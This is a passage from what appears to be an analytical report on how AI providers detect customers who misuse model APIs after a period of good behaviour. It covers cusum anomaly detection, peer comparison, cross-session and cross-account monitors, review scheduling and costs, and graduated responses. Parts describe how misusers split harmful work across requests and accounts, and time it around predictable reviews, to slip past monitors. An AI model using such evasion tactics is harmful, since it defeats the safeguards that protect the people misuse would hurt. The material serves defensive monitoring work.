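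Some of these summaries may also count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep such data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose. Totals for a large company will usually be exempt, but the rule may cover a profile of a self-employed developer or of one end user behind a safety identifier. A provider would then have to explain why it needs nine or twelve months of history. The argument above about slow changes is a reasonable justification for accounts with access to dangerous capabilities, but a weak one for ordinary accounts. In CBINEWS's article, the Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik cautions that whether a ZDR-based system meets rules such as GDPR depends on how the provider implements it and what regulators advise.

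Courts can demand whatever a provider stores. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including API output. The order did not cover API customers with ZDR, whose text OpenAI did not have. A company that chose ZDR to keep its text out of court would have the same worry about a long-lived summary, although the summary would reveal much less.

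Permanent summaries also make errors last longer. If a classifier mistakes a hospital's work on infections for weapons research, the wrong score disappears with a 30-day log, but in a permanent summary it could count against the hospital for years after the provider has deleted the text that could clear it. Customers who store their own text could use it in an appeal. For those who don't, the provider could show them their summaries and let them attach an explanation while the text still exists, though this would also show dishonest customers how their records look.

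## Detecting a change in a customer's behaviour

A provider with a record of a customer's past behaviour must still decide which changes a reviewer should examine. Most changes do not need review, because a legitimate change can leave the same traces as misuse.

### Signals and their innocent causes

| Source | Change that could accompany misuse | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and payment | A new country, device or card, or several new keys at once | A new employee, or a move to another cloud company |
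| Volume and timing | A lasting rise, or traffic at unusual hours | A product launch, or a job that runs overnight |
| Mix of topics | Requests in a subject the customer never used before | A new product or client |
| Refusals and flagged requests | More refusals, or higher classifier scores | A new model or classifier that reacts differently to the same requests |
| Links to other accounts | The same card, device or address as a banned account | A shared office, or a contractor who works for several customers |
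| Declared purpose | Traffic that no longer fits the customer's description | The business changed and nobody updated the form |

Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, measured how well some of these signals detected mobile phone cloning, a similar problem. Thieves in the 1990s copied a phone's identification numbers into another handset, and the owner got the bill. If the same number made two calls at once, or called from New York and then from Los Angeles 20 minutes later, two people were probably using it. These alarms were usually right, but they missed most days with fraud. They would work even less well for an API key, because an honest customer's software may run on servers in several countries at the same time.

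A detector that looked only for jumps in usage did much better. On the test data, fraud would have cost the phone company $18,111 with no detection. The usage detector cut the total to $6,938, including the time analysts spent on false alarms. But Fawcett and Provost point out that its mistakes annoy the best customers. It would also miss AI misuse that needs only a few answers.

A new topic is easiest to notice in an account with a narrow use. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes people who keep one credit card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so that any other purchase on either card looks odd. Similarly, if an API customer has a separate project for each product, an unusual request stands out in a project with one narrow use, but it might pass unnoticed under a key that the whole company shares. Providers therefore have a reason to compare each project,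 and not only the whole organisation, with its own history.

Flags become more informative as classifiers improve. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal calculations while it works. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text. At that setting, an honest customer running 1,000 sessions a day could have about 50 flagged on a normal day, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. The daily count would vary by about seven by chance alone. A lasting rise from 50 to 60 would be worth investigating, but five dangerous requests in a month would be too few to notice in the count.

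Links between accounts can expose someone who returns after a ban. Bolton and Hand report that when a phone company disconnects a fraudster, the same person often calls the same numbers from another account. For an AI provider, the equivalent might be an unusual set of instructions that reappears under a new name, though many honest developers copy their instructions from the same public examples.

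A provider can compare a customer's traffic with its declared purpose without any record of past behaviour, which most of the other signals require. The check therefore works from the customer's first day, and gradual change does not weaken it. It is less useful when the declaration is vague, because almost any traffic would fit a purpose such as "software development".

### Comparing a customer with its own past

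The same behaviour can be routine for one customer and strange for another. Fawcett and Provost imagine a phone company with half its customers in New York and half in Los Angeles, where thieves use each stolen number in the other city. Across all the calls, New York calls are no more suspicious than Los Angeles calls. The fraud becomes obvious only when the company compares where each call was made with where that customer normally calls from.

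Their system, DC-1, first analysed accounts with known fraud to find which changes usually came with it, such as calls from the Bronx at night. It then used 30 days of each customer's legitimate calls to record what was normal for that customer. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) gives example profiles, such as 12 calls in business hours, give or take five, and none from the South Bronx at night.

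After that, DC-1 measured how far each day was from normal in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much a figure varies. For example, if a customer averages five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. A night with three minutes scores zero because it is below average. DC-1 scored whole days because single calls varied too much, even for the same person. It weighted the scores from eleven such measures, added them up and raised an alarm if the total was high enough.

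DC-1 classified 92% of days correctly and cut the total cost to $5,403. The total was $6,557 with a set of thirteen hand-made detectors and $5,078 with the two combined. Combining several weak signals therefore worked better than relying on one, though the gain over the simple usage detector was modest. Fraud occurred on 20% of days in the test data, far more than a real phone company would see, so the 92% accuracy would not carry over to ordinary traffic.

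The phone company also learned which calls were fraudulent from victims who disputed their bills, but nobody disputes the bill of a sleeper account. A sleeper account's early good behaviour does give the provider the clean baseline that DC-1 needed. An account misused from its first day would have no honest period to compare with.

Comparing a customer's usage with its own past works best when that usage is steady. Suppose two customers average 100 requests a day, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 80. A day with 180 requests is eight standard deviations above average for the first customer and one for the second. Many small software companies have irregular traffic, so the provider would either miss more changes in their accounts or accept more false alarms.

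### Comparing a customer with its peers

Some changes affect many customers at once. If a provider releases a model that refuses more requests, refusals rise in thousands of accounts on the same day, and comparing each account with its own past would flag all of them. Peer group analysis avoids this by comparing an account with others that used to behave like it. Bolton and Hand mention this method as a way to detect money laundering.

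Weston, Hand and colleagues (2008) applied peer group analysis to payment cards in *Plastic card fraud detection using peer group analysis*. For each card account, they identified a group of accounts that had behaved similarly, on the assumption that the group would keep behaving alike. They explain that an account that then departs strongly from its group may be fraudulent, even though nobody has built a profile of that account alone.

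Suppose 50 travel agencies run chatbots on the same provider's model, and their traffic rises by about 40% every June. An agency whose traffic rises by 45% looks unusual compared with its own May but normal compared with the other 49. An agency whose traffic stays flat in June looks unusual only when compared with the others. The business may have closed, and somebody else may be using its account.

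The method depends on finding enough similar accounts to compare. Travel chatbots are numerous and similar, but a provider might have only a few dozen small security consultancies as customers, and one may test banks while another studies malware. The accounts with the most dangerous access are therefore likely to have the least useful peer groups. The method also cannot detect a sleeper account while that account still behaves like an honest member of its group.

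### Adding up small changes

A simple daily limit misses a small rise that lasts, but the cumulative-sum method, or cusum, can detect it. Cusum adds up each day's excess over normal, so several slightly high days in a row can raise an alarm even if no single day would. The method comes from factory quality control, where engineers use it to detect a machine slowly going out of adjustment.

The provider first standardises each day's figure:

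x_t = (figure on day t − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

It then updates a running total, S, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when

S_t ≥ h

Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative stops a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise. The threshold h sets how much evidence the provider requires before an alarm. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the size of the change the user wants to detect. Setting k = 0.5 therefore tunes the method to a lasting rise of one standard deviation.

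Suppose a consultancy normally sends 40 requests a day about attacking computer systems, with a standard deviation of 10. From day 4, its average rises to about 50. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the calculation might go like this:

| Day | Requests | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 36 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 58 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
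| 7 | 49 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 41 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 60 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 53 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 47 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 56 | 1.6 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the ninth day of the change. A daily limit set three standard deviations above average, at 70 requests, would not have raised an alarm, because the busiest day had only 60.

This version detects only rises, but falls can matter too, for instance when a company's ordinary traffic drops off after a sale. To detect both, the provider keeps a second total that adds −x_t instead of x_t, and raises an alarm if either total reaches h.

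Statisticians judge such a method by its average run length, which SAS defines as the expected number of samples before it signals. In the SAS manual page *XCHART Statement*, the two-sided version with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an average run length of 465.44 when nothing has changed and 10.38 after a shift of one standard deviation. With one sample a day, it would average about 465 days between false alarms and take about 10 days to detect a shift of that size. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also gives 465 for these settings. The rise-only version used in the example averages about 931 days between false alarms.

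Cusum's advantage is greatest for small changes. In a comparison by the statistics software maker JMP, a conventional chart, which tests each sample separately, took about 44 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift half that size, it took 155, while cusum took 38. The conventional chart also gave false alarms slightly more often, about once every 370 samples.

At one false alarm per account every 465 days, a provider with 100,000 honest accounts would get about 215 false alarms a day. Raising h to 6 would cut this to about 78 a day but lengthen the average time to detect a real one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 days to 12.4. Lowering h to 4 would shorten the detection time to 8.4 days but produce nearly 600 false alarms a day. Tracking ten signals per account at the original settings would produce about 2,150 false alarms a day.

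These figures assume that each day's result is independent of the last and follows a bell curve. API traffic often drops at weekends and comes in bursts, so a provider that ignored those patterns would probably get more false alarms than the table predicts. It could reduce the false alarms by comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

Cusum also needs a change that lasts, so a few dangerous requests in one afternoon may barely move the total.

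### Slow change and the choice of baseline

Honest customers gradually change how they use a service. Bolton and Hand therefore advise updating the model of normal behaviour, either at fixed times or continuously, to avoid false alarms. But if the model keeps updating, a slow move towards misuse can come to count as normal.

For example, the consultancy's share of requests about attacking systems rises from 2% to 20% over nine months, or about one percentage point every 15 days. If the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it trails the current share by only about one point, however far the share has risen since the start. If the share's normal day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of three points, that gap is about 0.34 standard deviations. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the cusum total keeps falling back towards zero. An alarm may occasionally occur by chance,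 but the rise itself never builds up enough evidence to trigger one.

If the baseline is fixed at the original 2%, the gap keeps growing. Without random variation, the total would reach 5 after about 44 days, when the share was still about 5%. The provider would then have more than seven months to act before the share reached 20%.

A fixed baseline also raises alarms for honest customers whose usage grows. A company that launches a successful product and permanently raises its traffic by one standard deviation would cause an alarm about every ten days until somebody reset its baseline. If 1% of the 100,000 accounts had grown this much, those 1,000 accounts alone would cause about 96 alarms a day. Somebody has to decide each time whether to reset the baseline, and a dishonest customer can offer a plausible explanation for the change, as a money launderer might to a bank.

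Bolton and Hand report a compromise from phone-fraud research, in which the company leaves out very suspicious scores when it updates a customer's baseline. This stops a sudden burst of fraud from becoming part of the baseline. It doesn't help with slow change, because no single day looks very suspicious.

A provider could instead keep two baselines, one moving and one fixed. It would use the moving baseline for daily alarms and compare each account with the fixed one only a few times a year, to limit the number of honest customers it questioned. For the fixed baseline, it would need to keep a summary of the account's behaviour for longer than a 30-day log lasts.

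Comparing an account with its peers can also reveal slow change. If similar consultancies stay near 2% while one rises to 20%, the provider can see the gap however gradually it opened. But the provider must keep the original peer group. If it chose new peers every month based on recent behaviour, it would end up comparing the consultancy with penetration-testing firms, and the account would look normal again.

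### Judging a user's requests together

Everything so far assumes that the provider can measure how suspicious a request is. The provider can't always do this by looking at one request at a time, because a customer can spread harmful work over many requests that each look harmless.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; later revised) tested whether a detector does better when it considers a user's requests together. The researchers started with two sets of questions in subjects such as biology, one that leading models almost always answered and one that they consistently refused. They had a language model break the questions into smaller ones, then labelled each smaller question harmless or harmful according to the set it came from.

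Each simulated user had between 10 and 400 past queries, drawn from the two sets of questions. Harmless users asked only questions from the first set, while harmful users mixed the two in varying proportions. A classifier scored every query, and the system kept each user's 30 most suspicious ones in a buffer. A language model then read the buffer and judged the user.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small safety classifier trained on examples of the same attack, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger general-purpose model. The extra history was therefore much more useful to a model that could reason about how the queries fitted together.

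However, false positives rose considerably for every classifier when harmful queries made up only a small share of a user's history, as is likely with a sleeper account.

The labels are also imperfect. A small question can be innocent even if it came from a question that models refuse, so some of the detector's apparent misses may be reasonable. The harmless users asked about the same specialised subjects as the harmful ones. This makes the test harder than if they had asked about unrelated subjects, but it is quite realistic for a provider trying to find one dishonest laboratory among its approved biology customers.

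The simulated histories were short compared with those of a business. An API customer that sends 10,000 requests a day could fill a buffer of 30 with false flags within hours. A provider would need a larger buffer or a separate one for each end user, and separate buffers again depend on the customer supplying honest safety identifiers.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) replaces the buffer with a checklist. Experts list the components a given kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model checks whether the AI's answers supplied any of them, and the system adds those to a permanent record for that user. It raises an alarm when the record contains enough components of any one attack.

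Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. Their percentages correspond to 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios.

| Detector | What it judges | Attacks caught (of 168) | Harmless scenarios flagged (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Each session separately | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | Components collected over all sessions | 126 | 6 |

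Looking across sessions made a large difference, but the choice between the two methods mattered much less. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector, which works much like the buffer in the 2025 study. Adding harmless sessions to an attacker's history had little effect on any of the three detectors. This is encouraging for detecting sleeper accounts, but many of the harmless scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to tell from an attack than specialised biology questions are.

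Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and making incendiary devices, and Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already described. It helps privacy because a provider could keep the checklist after deleting the text. But the record never shrinks, so an honest security firm might collect every component of a phishing attack over two years of training its clients' staff. An app with a million users would probably do so in a day if the provider kept one record for the whole company. For API customers, a provider would need to keep a record for each end user and let old entries expire, although expiry would make very slow misuse harder to detect.

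### Looking across accounts

All these detectors assume that each person uses only one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices, login tokens or IP addresses, but they didn't test this.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for links in the requests themselves. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews its requests together to check whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches this step, so most users would notice almost no delay.

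The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts, among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. To catch 85%, the system had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the monitor. The system also caught campaigns about 30% earlier than the monitor did.

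The system did better with only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, catching 81% to 87% of campaigns. The researchers found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Attacks would make up a far smaller share of a real provider's traffic than they did in either test, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

Six people who knew fully how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. Ambiguous requests stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers fixed this by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious examples. The system also caught some attacks it was not designed for. People trying to get round a model's safeguards tended to reuse variations of the same request, even after switching accounts.

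This kind of monitoring works better against a ring of sleeper accounts than against a single one, because it needs related requests from several accounts. It also conflicts with the new arrangements for zero data retention (ZDR). If each company's text sits in that company's own storage, a provider cannot easily show a language model similar requests from five different customers. The provider might still be able to compare the lists of numbers, but only if customers let it keep them.

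### What providers disclose about their own monitoring

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence by ChatGPT users. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only across several conversations. Automated systems examine content and behaviour, and when they flag an account, trained staff consider "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". If OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

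An outside test found no visible sign of this kind of monitoring. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 separate ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly triggered copyright refusals. ChatGPT behaved the same way at the start of each new conversation, with no warnings or extra caution. This is weak evidence that OpenAI ignores account history, because copyright requests are much less serious than planned violence, and outsiders cannot see whether a company is privately tracking violations or would react over a longer period.

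Both accounts concern ChatGPT rather than the API. In OpenAI's description, the history is also used after something else has flagged the account. OpenAI does not say there whether a change from the customer's usual behaviour would be enough to start a review if no single request or conversation looked harmful.

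## How often to re-check customers, and what it costs

Every alarm and scheduled review takes somebody's time, so a provider cannot look closely at all its customers every day. It has to choose when to look, and a patient misuser can plan around some schedules more easily than others.

### What a patient misuser can predict

Suppose a security consultancy needs one month to carry out its misuse, and a careful review during that month would expose it. If the provider reviews every customer each January, the consultancy can start in February and finish ten months before the next review. That review might still find the misuse in old records, if the provider has kept any, but it would be too late to stop the misuse.

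If the provider picks its dates at random and averages one review a year, the consultancy can't pick a month when it knows it won't be reviewed. But the chance of a review in any particular month is only 8%. To have an even chance of reviewing the consultancy during a month of misuse, the provider would need to average more than eight random reviews a year.

Customers can't predict when a triggered review will happen, but a customer whose traffic stays ordinary never triggers one. Continuous checks leave no gaps, but the software checks for the same things every day and finds nothing during a sleeper account's months of good behaviour.

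Reviewing a small number of accounts at random is useful alongside triggers because it can find misuse that the triggers miss and show how common misuse is across all accounts, which reviews of flagged accounts cannot do. If a provider thoroughly reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no misuse, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all accounts were being misused, provided the reviewers would have recognised misuse.

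Scheduling reviews at random also has a drawback, because some will fall a few days apart and give the provider almost no new information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) describes a similar tradeoff in a game where an attacker and a defender keep retaking control of the same system. Random moves avoid the predictability of strictly periodic ones but are spaced less efficiently. A provider could compromise by drawing each gap at random from between four and eight months, though the customer would then know that no review would come in the first four months after the last one.

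A provider could also concentrate reviews in bursts, for example by reviewing all its security customers in one randomly chosen month. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent periods of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for this theory in Belgian police data on traffic. But speeding is a common offence that drivers weigh against a fine, so the Belgian data provide little evidence about rare and carefully planned attacks.

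### Random inspections and periodic reviews

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) gives the fullest comparison of fixed and random schedules. In its economic model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes over time. The firm can make high quality more likely through effort, which costs it money and which nobody else can see. It earns more when its reputation is better, meaning that the public thinks its quality is more likely to be high. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator commits in advance to the best inspection policy that keeps the firm working hard at all times.

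Inspections in this model both motivate the firm and inform the regulator. If only motivation matters, the regulator should inspect at random at a constant rate, so that an inspection is equally likely next week no matter how long ago the last one was. With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection. The regulator must set the dates close enough together to keep the firm working even then, which is more inspection than the firm needs the rest of the time.

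If the firm would work hard anyway and the regulator only wants information, fixed inspection dates are better than random ones. Quality changes gradually, so an inspection soon after the last one reveals little, and a random schedule wastes money on some inspections that come too soon.

The difference can be large. Let T be the time until the next inspection. Let a be the rate at which the benefit of today's effort fades, both because the firm values the future less and because quality changes. Let b, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of effort relative to its reward. The firm keeps working as long as the expected value of e^(−aT) is at least b, which gives:

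longest fixed gap = ln(1/b) / a

lowest random rate = ab / (1 − b)

In one numerical example from Varas and his co-authors, a is 1.1 and b is 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, fixed inspections must come every 1.4 years, but random ones only every 3.2 years on average. Random timing produces the same effort with fewer than half the inspections.

When both motivation and information matter, the best policy can combine fixed and random inspections. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a set period, called a "holiday". When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap. Random inspections work better when maintaining quality is expensive for firms. They also work better when quality changes very quickly, because a firm could otherwise improve just before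 a scheduled inspection.

Varas and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which companies that received random workplace-safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies with no inspection. This is good evidence that random inspections change behaviour, but the experiment did not compare them with announced inspections.

The model fits an approved API customer that might become careless, for instance by letting former employees keep their access. That customer wants to stay approved, and the lapse lasts until somebody notices it. The model fits a sleeper account badly because the operator expects to lose the account, so the threat of a bad result does little to deter misuse. The misuse may also last only an afternoon and leave the account looking normal again, and the holiday from checks would give the operator a safe period. A provider could use the model's random timing without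 the holiday.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed inspection cycles work best when the firm can report its own lapses, with the inspector suspending the cycle until a reported lapse ends. OpenAI's biology programme already requires customers to report changes and suspected misuse. A predictable review date is reasonable for customers who report honestly, and is much easier to prepare for.

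### An illustrative formula for the review rate

The next calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't describe how any provider sets its schedule. Suppose a provider reviews each customer at random times, r times a month on average, and each review costs k. If a customer has turned to misuse, each review detects it with probability d. The provider then catches each such account at a rate of rd a month, so the account lasts 1/(rd) months on average after turning to misuse.

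If a turned account does h of harm a month, it does h/(rd) before the provider catches it. If each customer has a chance q of turning in any month, the total monthly cost per customer is about:

C = rk + hq/(rd)

More frequent reviews raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

r = √(hq/(kd))

Let h be $1,000,000, q be 1 in 100,000, k be $50 and d be 0.5. Then hq is $10 and kd is $25, so r is √0.4, or about 0.63 reviews a month, which is roughly one every seven weeks. The provider spends about $32 a month reviewing each customer, and about $32 a month in expected harm remains. With 100,000 customers, the provider would do 63,000 reviews a month, although on average only one customer a month would start misusing the API.

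| Harm per month | Chance that a review catches misuse | Best gap between reviews | Total monthly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 16 months | $6 |
| $1,000,000 | 50% | 7 weeks | $63 |
| $100,000,000 | 50% | 5 days | $632 |
| $1,000,000 | 5% | 2 weeks | $200 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5 days | $632 |

The justified frequency of reviews rises with the square root of possible harm, so a hundredfold rise in harm justifies ten times as many reviews. This supports reviewing an account approved for security research far more often than a recipe app, but not in proportion to the difference in danger.

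The last two rows show where the formula fails. The number of reviews it gives rises as each review gets worse at catching misuse, and grows without limit as d approaches zero, even though repeating a check that catches nothing does no good.

The error comes from assuming that misuse continues until a review catches it. In practice the attack finishes, a victim complains or another safeguard blocks it. If misuse ends in one of these ways after L months on average, with the same chance each month, the cost becomes:

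C = rk + hq/(rd + 1/L)

Reviews are then worth doing only if d is greater than k/(hqL²). With the same numbers and an L of six months, the threshold is about 14%. At a d of 50%, the best gap between reviews lengthens from seven weeks to a little over three months. At a d of 5%, the provider is better off doing no reviews. A provider that followed the first formula anyway would spend $100 a month on each customer to avoid $22.50 of harm. It would do better to spend the money on reviews that catch more misuse.

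Both versions also assume that each review has an independent chance of success, but a second reviewer who reads the same records will probably miss what the first one missed. They also assume that harm builds up steadily. If the operator of a sleeper account does all the damage in one day, even weekly reviews will usually come too late. No provider knows q or h precisely, though the square root reduces the effect of errors. If customers turn four times as often as the provider thought, it should review only twice as often.

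### What a review costs

The $50 in the example is close to an official estimate for banks. In 2024, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* estimated that identifying and verifying a business customer's owners, and recording the results, takes 80 minutes per new account. At $48.95 an hour for a compliance officer, including benefits, this comes to about $65. Across all the institutions the rule covers, FinCEN estimated a total of 7.6 million hours and $373 million a year.

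These figures are rough. The 80 minutes is the midpoint of a range of 40 to 120 minutes that a banking group suggested in comments on a FinCEN notice published at the end of 2019. In 2024 a trade association that polled 143 banks told FinCEN that the agency's estimates were still too low, but did not offer better ones. FinCEN's total had fallen from 12.2 million hours in 2020, mainly because it received a more accurate count of mutual funds, not because the checks had become faster.

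The estimate is also for opening an account, not re-checking one. A re-check could take less time, because the bank already has a file, or more, because somebody has to study months of activity. FinCEN recently decided to stop requiring banks to verify owners again at every new account. An estimate of the savings might have shown what repeat checks cost, but Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, points out that FinCEN didn't publish one because it had too little public data on how often existing customers open further accounts.

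A simple identity check is much cheaper. FinCEN estimates that collecting a new customer's identity details takes two minutes, which costs about $1.63 at the same hourly rate. The American Bankers Association thinks two minutes is too low, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). It also estimates that US banks open 140 million to 160 million accounts a year, while FinCEN estimates about four million. At the association's volume, two minutes per account adds up to about five million hours a year.

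In the first formula, the lowest achievable cost is 2√(hqk/d), so a review's effect on cost depends on k/d, its price divided by its chance of catching a turned account. A $50 review that catches half of turned accounts has a ratio of 100. A $1.63 identity check has the same ratio if it catches 1.6% of them. It might manage that where customers often sell their accounts to strangers, but it would catch almost none of the sleeper accounts that people run under their own names.

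Besides taking staff time, reviews lose the provider some honest customers, who will leave rather than send their documents again. If one in 200 left after each request, and each was worth $5,000 in future profit (both numbers are invented), every review would cost the provider another $25. In the first formula, this would lengthen the best gap between reviews from seven weeks to more than eight. A provider can avoid this cost by reviewing traffic without contacting the customer, and asking for documents only when it finds a reason in the traffic.

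### How the US government replaced fixed re-checks

The US government has moved millions of people with security clearances from fixed-interval checks to continuous ones. It used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearance every five years and those with secret clearance every ten, as FEDmanager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* explains. Software now searches criminal and other records automatically and alerts security staff, who decide whether to investigate.

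The Defense Department had enrolled all 3.6 million of its clearance holders by 2021, and the rest of the national security workforce was enrolled by January 2025. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), 78% of the people the government vets were enrolled by mid-2026. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the checks, scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 and only 73 in the second quarter of 2026. It then stopped doing them, with a few exceptions.

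Continuous vetting can reveal a problem years before a periodic reinvestigation would. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports two examples from DCSA's director. In one, an alert revealed an arrest warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation. In the other, an alert three days after a person's enrolment showed that another agency was investigating them for possible terrorism. The government already had that information, and continuous vetting passed it to the office that controlled the clearance. The agency chose these successes, so they don't show how much earlier continuous vetting reveals a typical problem.

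*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, calculates from official data that the system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025. An alert counts as new if nobody had already reported the problem. At the same rate, an AI provider with 100,000 customers would get about 12 alerts a day, far fewer than the 215 daily false alarms in the cusum example, though a records search and a traffic detector look for very different things.

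Somebody still has to resolve each alert. The number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, and that DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. The government saved the cost of scheduled reinvestigations but had to take on the work of resolving alerts, which it could not schedule.

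The Defense Department expected to finish its new vetting system in 2019, but GAO (2026), the auditor that works for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the system had been repeatedly delayed and that the earlier cost estimate was unreliable. Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told* gives a projected cost of $4.6 billion, with $2.2 billion still to spend through 2031. That pays for all kinds of background investigation, not only continuous vetting. Agencies that GAO surveyed in 2025 reported better access to real-time information about their staff, but also problems connecting their computer systems to the new one.

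The government's own assessment is also mixed. The council rated progress on managing risk "Poor" in mid-2026 because delays in improving continuous vetting limited its effectiveness. The council expects full continuous vetting for national security staff in the 2028 financial year.

DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) still requires contractors' staff with security clearances to submit a new questionnaire every five years. The questionnaire can cover matters that no database records, and a false answer gives the government a reason to act.

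Continuous vetting mostly finds events that are recorded elsewhere, such as arrests. Someone quietly planning to misuse their clearance may have no such record, and the operator of a sleeper account may not either. An AI provider has an advantage because the misuse passes through its own systems. But if it replaces scheduled reviews with alerts, it will need enough staff from the start to follow them up.

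### Responses short of closing the account

An alert or a review rarely proves misuse, so a provider needs responses that match how strongly it suspects a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic already use several of the steps below in some form, such as warnings, requests for identification and narrower access. The ordering and the costs are this report's analysis, not either company's policy.

| Response | Effect on a misuser | Cost to the provider | Cost to an honest customer |
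|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely without saying so | None until the provider acts | Reviewers' time, and harm continues meanwhile | Less privacy |
| Pause any increase in access | Delays the privilege they are waiting for | Some lost sales | Slower growth |
| Ask about the change | Warns them, but tests their story | Time to check the answer | Time to reply |
| Require step-up verification | Can expose a thief or a buyer of the account | Cost of the check, and some customers leave | Time, and sensitive documents |
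| Remove reduced refusals or lower the cap | Blocks or slows the most dangerous use | Lost revenue and complaints | Some work stops |
| Suspend one key, user or project | Stops that route, unless they have another | Support and appeals | One product stops |
| Suspend the whole organisation | Stops all use of the account | Possible loss of the customer | Every product stops |

Pausing an increase in access is an unusually efficient measure against a sleeper account because it withholds the particular privilege the operator has spent months working towards, while an honest customer can usually carry on with its existing access for another week. A pause does nothing if the operator already has everything they need.

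Silently watching a suspicious account burdens an honest customer the least, but it can allow the most harm to everyone else. In the earlier example, an account that has turned to misuse does $1,000,000 of harm a month, or about $33,000 a day. If the provider's suspicion is correct, watching for ten days to be sure allows about $330,000 of harm.

Comparing the harm an action would prevent with its cost to honest customers can help a provider decide when to take stronger action. Suppose a type of alert has a precision of 2%, meaning that 2% of the accounts it flags are being misused, and suspension costs an honest customer $2,000 a day. For each flagged account, suspension would prevent about $660 of expected harm a day but impose about $1,960 of expected cost on honest customers. Removing reduced refusals might cost an honest customer only $200 a day, which would be worthwhile even if it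 stopped only half of the harm. Suspension would become worthwhile once precision reached about 6%, for example because a second, independent signal pointed to the same account.

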